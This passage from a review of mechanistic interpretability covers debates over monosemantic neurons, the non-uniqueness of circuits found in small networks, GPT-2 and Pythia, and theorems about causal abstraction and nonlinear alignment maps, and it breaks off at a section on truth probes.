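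Combinations of neurons can also be easier to interpret than single ones. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no dedicated "red" neuron. Some transcoder entries combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this as preliminary evidence of real polysemanticity that a dictionary can resolve, though they are unsure whether the model itself represents "red" this way.

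The best unit for practical uses may depend on the task. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally beat keyword search but did worse than trained classifiers. They worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour.

### Superposition outside the neurons

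Clean neurons would not rule out superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that transformers use something like superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. One reason is that the stream needs much more compression. In Pythia-1b, for example, 131,072 neurons across 16 layers all write to a stream of 2,048 numbers, so their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other.

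Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. As further evidence, a method for splitting a model's weights into parts found fewer active parts in the feed-forward layers than there were neurons. If Linsefors is right, researchers could study feed-forward layers through their neurons but would still need other methods for the residual stream.

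### How many neurons a model needs

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that several researchers objected to Cammarata's essay soon after it appeared. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that makes the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, and that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it did not significantly change the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

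The measurements in the November papers partly address the complaint that the essay was a hunch. They do less to address Hilton's objection, because even if every neuron had a clear description, researchers would still have to explain how large numbers of neurons work together.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how large those numbers are. The study took Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as a fixed limit and asked how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to stay within it. These are the results for the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts:

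| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell in every family as models got larger. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose. Whether larger models are "sparser" therefore depends on whether we measure the share or the number of neurons needed.

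This makes it hard to follow a large model's computation neuron by neuron, but it is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one job. A larger model could use more neurons because each one represents something more specific, as Cammarata reports for image networks.

The study also raises doubts about Goodfire's figure of 7.8% for the share of active neurons the model keeps. Tigges and colleagues left one expert, which is active for every token, untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert's neurons in the count, the share rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced it to 12% for the same rise in loss.

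Expert neurons may look clean partly because of the router. If it sends an expert only certain kinds of token, the expert's neurons will seem selective because they never receive anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai did not repeat this test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

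### What measurement can decide

Some of these disagreements have definite answers. Anyone with InceptionV1's weights can check whether any later neuron uses the dog neurons' activations to detect cars. Researchers can also test Goodfire's descriptions on passages chosen to be misleading, repeat the router test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and compare neurons with dictionaries on more behaviours.

Other answers depend on a threshold. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the Titanic, whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Suppose its activation is 10 for the Titanic, 4 for other voyages and 2 for steam engines:

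| Count activations above | What the neuron responds to | Number of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The Titanic | One |
| 3 | The Titanic and other voyages | One broad job or two related ones |
| 1 | The Titanic, other voyages and steam engines | One theme or up to three jobs |

The threshold also matters in real models. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested how easily a judge could tell one unit's examples from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder entries on examples from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range. Researchers can address this by reporting results at several thresholds. Goodfire's ablation results support focusing mainly on strong activations, but the small rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, so weak activations could still matter for rare inputs.

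Even with a threshold, someone has to decide whether ships and steam engines belong together before the last column of the table is settled. Cammarata mentions a similar choice about closely related idioms in two languages, and doubts that much depends on it. Tigges and colleagues try to avoid the problem by counting a neuron's roles in circuits instead of its topics, but they have to decide how similar two circuits must be to count as one mode. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim. If its labellers and Cammarata define "one job" differently, they could get different percentages from the same activations.

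## Whether a behaviour has one circuit

Many units work together to produce a behaviour, so researchers look for circuits. Several recent studies have found many different circuits for the same task that pass the usual tests, although researchers often write about "the" circuit as if there were only one.

### How researchers find and score circuits

Most methods treat the network as a graph. In a transformer, the nodes are usually attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge joins two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. Mahale counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small. A circuit is a subset of a network's edges. To test one, researchers run the model with only the circuit's edges intact and replace what passes along the others, either with zeros or with values from a prompt that lacks the necessary information.

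Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, compare four search methods:

- **ACDC** works backwards from the output and removes each edge whose loss changes the output probabilities by less than a set threshold.
- **EAP** (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once, and keeps the edges with the highest scores.
- **Edge Pruning** learns an on-off switch for each edge by gradient descent.
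- **DiscoGP** also learns switches, but sets everything outside the circuit to zero, so the circuit has to work by itself.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) scores a circuit on how closely its output matches the full model's, how often it gives the right answer, how often the model is still right without it, and what share of the model's edges it contains.

### Why a perfect score may not be enough

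*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network receives a bit X and copies it to two nodes, A and B. Its output is 1 if either node is 1. Three circuits reproduce its behaviour exactly, but they make different predictions when someone intervenes:

| Circuit | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, with A set to 1 | X = 0, with B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
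| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because it leaves a tie between A and B and rules out the only circuit that describes the whole network. The two interventions settle the matter, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

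In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, the earlier problem of telling whether two bits differ. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit.

They ran each circuit by itself and found 85 that got every answer right. For each of these, they looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, consistently with the neurons that feed into it. They found 45,543 readings in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

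A single neuron can have several readings because someone has to choose which activations count as 1. In another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list two possible thresholds for the same neuron, −0.003 and 0.321. Suppose its activations are as follows:

| Input bits | Activation | Above −0.003? | Above 0.321? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| One of each | 0.15 | yes | no |
| Both 1 | −0.15 | no | no |

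The neuron computes "not both" with the lower threshold and "neither" with the higher one. Both readings can be part of a complete and correct account of how the network computes XOR.

The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms for XOR. They tried to match each algorithm's intermediate steps to groups of neurons, counting only matches with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm, so these criteria didn't determine which algorithm the network runs or where it runs it.

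They then repeated both searches on networks of different widths, trained on various logic gates. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons per layer to 910,000 with five, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but going beyond four gates didn't reduce them significantly further. The reduction fits the researchers' expectation that a network with more to do has less spare capacity.

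Because the search was exhaustive, the result is strong evidence that zero error and 100% IIA don't guarantee a unique explanation, since one network with two perfect explanations is enough to show this. It is much weaker evidence about language models. An XOR network has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so an explanation has few chances to fail. In these experiments, the number of explanations rose with network size and fell with the number of tasks, and language models are far larger and do far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 circuits in part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, but the layers they searched had only three neurons each.

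Some of the variety also comes from describing everything in logic gates. The neuron in the table roughly tracks how many of the bits are 1, and each gate partly describes that count.

### Two circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen and colleagues searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits that complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They ran DiscoGP once, then again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit.

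| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits shared 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On other benchmark tasks, the overlap was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

The last row of the table suggests that the two circuits are not independent mechanisms. Removing A leaves 93% of B's edges in place, yet the model does no better than guessing. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the rest of the network interferes with what remains of B.

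Other evidence also supports a shared core. Across 20 runs with the penalty, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in every circuit. This is a strict test, since an edge with an 80% chance of appearing in each run would have only about a 1% chance of appearing in all 20. Still, a circuit of just those 11 edges had over 90% accuracy. Three edges, forming a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output, were enough for 86.7%. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three, DiscoGP could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

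They argue that no single one of these three edges is necessary, because removing any one from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This difference is hard to interpret, because cutting one link in a path should break it as completely as cutting two. They also split the task into two sentence patterns and found sparse circuits for each that did the task well without any of the three edges. So whether the core is necessary depends on whether the two patterns count as one task.

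The paper's theoretical argument for expecting many circuits relies on counting. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 edges out of 20. If the output could take only 1,000 distinguishable values, many of these circuits would have to produce the same value. The argument assumes that the effects of edges roughly add up and that small changes in the output don't alter the answer. But with two prompts there are a million possible pairs of outputs, more than the number of circuits, so counting no longer guarantees a match. Two matching circuits might also differ by only a few edges. The paper's theorem assumes rather than proves that two sets of edges with little overlap have matching effects.

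### Variations on one copying mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a task in which a model is given a series of random words, then the start of the same series again, and has to supply the next word. They drew the words from one of four frequency bands in the training data, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

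The circuits differed in many of their edges. In Pythia-1.4b, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three runs for the same condition. Two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of their edges on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. But in every model, a circuit from one run was about as accurate on another run's test data as on its own. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. ACDC apparently found the same mechanism each time, plus a varying set of interchangeable extra edges.

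To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained six small transformers to use two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the rules. However, the tests can't detect differences between features within one component.

They also found that a common way of scoring circuits is too lenient. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. In Pythia-1.4b, this raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points.

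### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

Cammarata's essay on neurons describes a group of 18 neurons in Qwen3-32B whose removal made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary. He used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons so he could test all 4,096 subsets of each group.

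His first experiment used questions about capital cities. Setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect, so the chosen group would pass the usual check. But replacing the group's activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations barely vary from question to question. The model's preference depends on these neurons being active, but there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular city.

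The second experiment used questions with an intermediate step, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question of who the main character is. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three models, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that worked had between four and eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer.

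This doesn't necessarily mean that the model has two mechanisms. The neurons' effects roughly added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the preference for the right answer by 0.5. If the preference starts at 2.8, any six neurons can reverse it, so the group splits into two halves that are each sufficient. If it starts at 4.8, reversing it takes ten neurons, so any two sufficient subsets must overlap. Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate subsets existed in 13 of 15 cases with a preference below 4, but in only 4 of 13 with a stronger one. He chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, so this result is exploratory.

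### Consistency and specificity

If a circuit describes how a model does a task, it should recur across examples of the task and matter less for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026) tested both properties in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, using six tasks, five models and two methods for finding circuits. They built a circuit for each example and defined the task's circuit as the units that appeared in at least half of the example circuits.

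| Units | Method | Share of an example's circuit that is in the task's circuit (median) | Extra loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | Gradient-based (EAP-IG) | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Gradient-based (EAP-IG) | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

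Circuits made of large components are consistent, but they consist largely of MLP blocks that the model needs for almost everything, so they aren't specific to one behaviour. Neuron circuits are specific but inconsistent. Some of that inconsistency is probably legitimate, since different science questions require different facts. In one model, circuits made of sparse autoencoder entries behaved much like neuron circuits.

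The circuits found depended more on the method than on the task. The two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical. The gradient-based method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

### The effect of an analyst's choices

Mahale measured how much the conclusion depends on reasonable choices such as how to ablate edges, which score to use and which prompts to run. Each option came from published code, and he tried 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 Small, again with the Mary and John task. Of these, 7,561 produced an acceptable circuit. He then used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Each statement listed the layers responsible and gave the number of components.

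Two combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) to late ones. The choice of score mattered most, but standardising it reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statement, the disagreement was 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits.

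Some of this disagreement comes from counting poor circuits as valid. About a third of the 7,561 circuits had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits gave the right name about 51% of the time, close to guessing. Almost all the circuits passed a test that measures the damage from removing a circuit, but 78% failed one that measures how well the circuit works alone.

Larger circuits did the task well, but Mahale doubts that they are interchangeable. He measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two circuits agree on which examples they get right no more often than expected from their accuracies. Kappa was 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every size. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that their circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but those circuits were right about 88% to 96% of the time, so they would agree on about 79% to 92% of examples even if their errors were unrelated.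 The copying circuits are equivalent in average accuracy, but may not be on individual inputs.

### Redundancy or loose criteria

Both seem to contribute. Loose criteria clearly do, because circuits found under stricter ones share more of their edges. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning and required only that a circuit rank the right name above the wrong one, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their edges. When they required a circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every word, the least similar pair shared 34.0%.

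The circuit a search finds also depends on how the researcher defines the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on an equal mixture of two tasks reproduces the model's behaviour on both, while a circuit found on either task alone does not. A search will therefore return a single circuit for any set of examples, even if the model handles them in different ways.

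But 34.0% is far from complete agreement, and networks have real redundancy, such as backup components that become active after an ablation. If a network has two routes to the same answer, two circuits can both be correct, like A and B in the small example. They conflict only if someone presents one as the whole mechanism. The two readings of the XOR neuron are harder to reconcile, as are the statements about early and late layers.

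### Whether to accept several explanations

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which several explanations are acceptable if each one lets us predict or control the network. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Insisting on a single explanation may also mean choosing on weak grounds. Méloux and colleagues doubt that we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it has one more node.

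The comparison with physics holds only if the rival explanations agree on every input and intervention, but circuits usually agree only on those that someone has tested. "A only" and "B only" predict the same outputs until someone sets A to 1. If an engineer disabled A to stop the behaviour, B would still produce it. The disagreement is also a problem for auditors, because two competent people could examine the same model and file contradictory reports. Mahale proposes accepting a claim only if most reasonable analyses support it. His most lenient standard is 80% support, and the leading claim achieved about half that.

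*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view too, but recommends reporting all the explanations that fit instead of choosing one. Adding a new kind of test can shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly but can never enlarge it. For the network with two routes, researchers would first report that either route is sufficient and, after the interventions, that the network uses both.

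## Whether any network can be read as running any algorithm

The XOR networks had many perfect explanations, even though each one had to match an algorithm's steps to particular groups of neurons. With more freedom in the matching, a network might fit every algorithm for its task, and perfect IIA would then be no evidence of which one it runs. Long before anyone raised this problem for neural networks, philosophers debated a similar one, whether rocks and walls can be read as running any algorithm.

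### Rocks, walls and automata

A finite-state automaton is a simple model of a computer, with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. A turnstile is an example, since a coin unlocks it and walking through locks it again. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. Shagrir, another philosopher, notes that John Searle made a similar claim in 1992 when he said that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar. If they are right, and having a mind only requires running the right program, then rocks and walls have minds too.

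The argument relies on a rock never being in exactly the same physical state twice. Suppose it passes through states p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ while a turnstile goes from locked to unlocked, back to locked and back to unlocked. We can define "locked" as "p₁ or p₃" and "unlocked" as "p₂ or p₄". With these definitions, the rock goes through the turnstile's states in the right order, and similar definitions would work for any other sequence.

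Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that this isn't enough. An automaton's rules are conditional. For example, a locked turnstile would stay locked if someone pushed it, whether or not anyone does. Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock did, so they don't specify what it would have done after a push. Chalmers also required the system to have separate parts whose causal relations match those between the parts of the automaton's state.

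Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open physical system implements the *trace* of an automaton. A trace is the series of states the automaton passes through in one run. It covers only what happened, so the disagreement is about whether implementation also depends on what would have happened under other conditions.

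### Interventions as tests of what would have happened

Researchers can run this kind of test on a neural network. In the task with four objects, an interchange intervention shows what the network would have answered if the first pair had matched. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses such tests to define implementation. Under its definition, a network implements an algorithm if we can describe its activations in new coordinates, without losing information, so that groups of these coordinates respond to interventions as the algorithm's variables do.

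The function φ that gives the new coordinates is called the alignment map. As in distributed alignment search, researchers make the swap in the new coordinates and then apply the inverse φ⁻¹ to recover an ordinary activation. Distributed alignment search usually restricts φ to rotations, but the general theory of causal abstraction doesn't require this.

### The theorem

In July 2025, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on φ, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, with an IIA of 100%. The theorem has five assumptions:

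1. **The inputs are countable**, meaning that someone could list them one by one. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. **Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.** Sutter and colleagues prove that this almost always holds for transformers with random weights.
3. **Every layer has, for each possible answer, some activation that would make the network give it.** This can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models in practice.
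4. **The algorithm fits inside the network.** Each of its variables can have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. **The network solves the task** for every input.

The proof turns φ into a lookup table. Suppose a network computes whether two bits differ, and one of its layers has two neurons. Number the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 from 1 to 4, and let φ map the activation for input n to the coordinates (n, n). The first coordinate is for the algorithm's variable and the second is the spare. Either coordinate alone identifies the input.

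Now consider two algorithms. The first stores the first bit, and answers "yes" if it differs from the second bit. The other stores whether both bits are 1, and answers "yes" if at least one bit is 1 and the stored value is false. Copying the first coordinate from a source to a base gives these results:

| Source | Base | Coordinates after the swap | Answer if the variable is the first bit | Answer if the variable is "both are 1" |
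|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 01 | (3, 2) | no | yes |
| 11 | 10 | (4, 3) | yes | no |
| 00 | 11 | (1, 4) | yes | yes |

The coordinates (3, 2) identify both inputs, so they determine what each algorithm would answer. They occur only after a swap, so φ⁻¹ can send them to any unused activation. We choose one that makes the network answer "no" to match the first algorithm, or "yes" to match the second. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. There are uncountably many of them but only countably many swapped combinations, so an unused one is always available. Sutter and colleagues repeat this construction layer by layer.

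The network contributes very little to this match. It only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer, while φ computes what the algorithm would do. The construction also needs activations with unlimited precision, which no real computer has.

Geiger, Harding and Icard treat the theorem as a stronger version of Putnam's argument. It is narrower in one way, because it covers only algorithms and networks that perform the same task, which excludes objects like rocks. But it overcomes Chalmers's first objection, because the match holds for every swap of values that real inputs can produce, including swaps of several variables at once. Counterfactual tests therefore no longer rule out the unwanted matches.

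### What learned maps could do

Sutter and colleagues then tested whether training can find such maps. They compared maps that use the neurons as they are, linear maps (here only rotations and reflections), and nonlinear maps made from reversible neural networks of up to ten layers.

Their first network had three hidden layers of 16 neurons and solved the four-object task with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, IIA for the algorithm that compares both pairs fell substantially in the third layer, suggesting the comparisons are harder to manipulate there. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. On networks with random weights, the most complex maps reached over 80% IIA, where guessing would score about 50%.

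They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on a version of the Mary and John task. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first or second. With nonlinear maps, IIA reached 100% on models with random weights at every size. Even after full training, only the two larger models learned the task.

A random network doesn't meet the fifth assumption, but it can still pass this test. Without a swap, φ⁻¹ undoes φ and the network gives its usual wrong answer. After a swap between two different inputs, the map can output an activation that leads to the right answer. IIA counts only the answers after swaps, so it can be far higher than the network's own accuracy.

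Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect alignment in the 410-million-weight model only at the end of training, and their IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to believe that the model stores the variable linearly, but they can't justify the inference formally. The linear maps' IIA was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even these maps may have learned part of the task.

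### The algorithm that didn't fit

One algorithm for the four-object task stores the identity of the first object and does the rest in one step. It stayed near 50% with every kind of map. This seems to contradict the theorem, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether one of its assumptions had failed. They found no two inputs with the same activation among 1.28 million, which suggests that the second assumption was close enough to true.

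The more likely cause is that the map was too small. When trained on 1.28 million swaps, its IIA stayed at or below 55% even on those same swaps. When trained on only 1,000, it reached 99% on them, presumably by memorising them. The network also made the objects' identities hard for the map to recover, though it had not erased them. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same two comparison results were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest for inputs with different results were about 0.015 apart.

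Geiger, Harding and Icard cite this as evidence that the maps are strikingly difficult to find. They were difficult to find for this algorithm, but the same kind of map easily matched the others. The failed search may still be informative, since the network keeps the information relevant to this algorithm only in a barely usable form.

### Networks built to run a known algorithm

The clearest test used networks whose algorithm the researchers had chosen. The inputs were three pairs of objects. Let P, Q and R stand for "the first pair matches", "the second pair matches" and "the third pair matches". The right answer is

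(P and Q) or (Q and R)

which is logically the same as

Q and (P or R)

One algorithm computes the two brackets in the first formula and then combines them. The other computes Q and "P or R". Sutter and colleagues trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to store the second's. They then searched for both algorithms in both networks. The approximate IIA in the second layer was:

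| Algorithm built into the network | Algorithm tested | Linear map | Nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 100% | Nearly 100% |
| First | Second | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| Second | First | 65% | 100% |
| Second | Second | 100% | 100% |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times, and nonlinear maps almost erased the difference between the algorithms. But this test favours linear maps, because training had put each variable in its own set of neurons. It doesn't show that linear maps would find the right algorithm in a network that stores its variables nonlinearly.

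### Whether the maps work on new inputs

The theorem shows only that a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as an extreme case of overfitting, since constructing it requires perfect knowledge of the network and all its activations. The theorem may therefore be irrelevant to maps that researchers learn from data.

However, the learned maps also worked on test inputs not used in training. In the language-model experiments, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, even the nonlinear map failed on the random 410-million-weight model. On the fully trained model, the nonlinear map still reached 100%, and the linear map did reasonably well.

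This result separates a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't, which ordinary IIA failed to do. It suggests that the map for the random model depended on names it was trained on. But success on new inputs may still not determine the algorithm. In the experiment with three pairs, the nonlinear maps matched both algorithms even though the test objects were new random vectors.

### Restricting the maps to linear ones

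The theorem doesn't apply if φ has to be linear, but that restriction assumes that networks store variables linearly, which researchers are still trying to find out. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe an exception to linear storage in small recurrent networks that repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol as a direction and its position as a length, so copies of the same symbol at different positions lie on one line. In 2025 they knew of no nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which Geiger co-wrote, still searches only linear subspaces.

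A search limited to linear maps may also miss a change in how a network stores variables. In a network trained normally on the three-pair task, linear IIA for the first algorithm rose early in training and then fell in the last two layers, while nonlinear IIA stayed nearly perfect. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the network first stored the variables in a simple form and later in a nonlinear one. If so, a researcher who used only linear maps would wrongly conclude that the network had stopped using the algorithm.

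Linear maps can also produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested an algorithm that chooses a singular verb after "man" and a plural verb after "woman", which no competent English model should use. Suppose an activation is (g, n), where g is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and the model chooses a plural verb if n is above 0. Both nouns are singular, so their activations are (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and gender has no effect on the verb.

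We can define new coordinates u = g and w = n − g. "Man" becomes (−1, 0) and "woman" becomes (1, −2). Copying u from "woman" into "man" gives (1, 0). Converting back gives g = 1 and n = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model produces a plural verb. The new coordinates connect g, which distinguishes the inputs, to n, which controls the output, although the model doesn't connect them.

A rotation can't do this in the example. Swapping along a single direction at angle θ to the g axis raises n by sin 2θ, which is at most 1, so n goes from −1 to at most 0. A plural verb requires n above 0. The linear map succeeds because it can stretch the change. *Parasite Features* also proves a version of the result for rotations, under stricter conditions.

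The researchers found the same effect in pythia-1b, using maps that rotate the activations and then apply a general linear map to just two dimensions. They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on two-digit addition, where a natural hypothesis is that the model stores whether to carry a 1. In 27 + 64 = 91, for example, the units add to 11, so a 1 is carried. If the hypothesis is right, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into this problem should change the answer to 81. Rotations couldn't produce this change reliably, but the slightly more flexible maps could.

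Two further checks suggested that this was not how the model adds:

- **Where ordinary inputs lie.** In the two dimensions that the map found, one direction separated sums with a carry from those without, and another at right angles to it changed the answer by 10. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does use, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.
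- **What happens without the two dimensions.** Removing them reduced the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average.

The second check isn't conclusive, because other components may compensate or the model may store the carry nonlinearly. Still, the checks provide evidence beyond a high IIA. They resemble the earlier tests for dormant pathways, except that here the direction controlling the output can be in normal use, so looking for unusual activations may not reveal the problem.

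### The price of a more complex map

Another response is to allow nonlinear maps but prefer simpler ones. Results from the 410-million-weight Pythia model give this some support. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even at the start, when the model's weights were random. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. The complexity of the map needed for a given IIA therefore shows a change during training that the eight-layer map's IIA doesn't.

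Suppose a linear map reaches 90% accuracy for one algorithm, while a four-layer map reaches 99% for another. To say which algorithm the network runs, we need to know how many percentage points of accuracy justify an extra layer, and researchers haven't agreed on a number. Sutter and colleagues note that the dispute over probe strength, which had the same problem, was never resolved. Description length would put accuracy and map complexity on a common scale, but, as with probes, the result could depend on the choice of code.

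Information-based measures don't remove the difficulty either. Some give a higher score to a description that discards details of the input but keeps what matters for the output. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that such criteria capture what information is present but not how the system transforms it. Two algorithms could therefore score the same while computing the answer differently.

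Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of map case by case. Researchers with independent reasons to expect linear storage should use linear maps, and others will have to trade off complexity against accuracy.

### Accepting the theorem and asking for more

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, with unrestricted maps, a network implements all these algorithms. On their view, this means only that we could in principle control the network in the way each algorithm describes. They argue that not every such claim explains much. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit is a faithful interpretation of itself, which is a simpler example of a match that is valid but not useful.

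They illustrate their view with a circuit for the four-object task. It computes D₁, whether the first pair matches, and D₂, the final answer, directly from all four objects. It never separately computes whether the second pair matches, but we can recover this, since the second pair matches exactly when D₁ equals D₂. If we use D₁ and this recovered value as coordinates, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares both pairs.

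However, making the circuit behave as if the first pair matched is awkward. We have to set D₁ to "true" and also replace the rule for D₂ with one that looks only at the last two objects. We can work out from the algorithm how to control the circuit, but many people would deny that the circuit uses that algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation should also predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training. For example, if a child compares both pairs in a task with shapes and faces, we would expect the child to succeed when arrows replace the faces, once the child can tell the arrows apart. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which causal variables found with linear maps helped predict how language models would perform on altered versions of a task.

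This makes part of the dispute testable. By this standard, the map for the random language model explains little, because it failed on new names. The three-pair networks are harder to judge, since maps for both algorithms worked on new objects. Sutter and colleagues drew the new objects the same way as the training objects, so a different kind of input might still distinguish the two algorithms.

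## What a feature is about: truth probes and descriptions in words

When researchers match part of a network to a variable in an algorithm, they give the variable a name, such as "the first pair matches". By naming it, they make the last of the five claims, that the state is about this property and not a correlated one. Truth is a useful test case because a probe that could detect what a language model represents as true would help people catch deceptive output. But truth is hard to isolate, because many other properties coincide with it on most sentences.

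### Three criteria for representation

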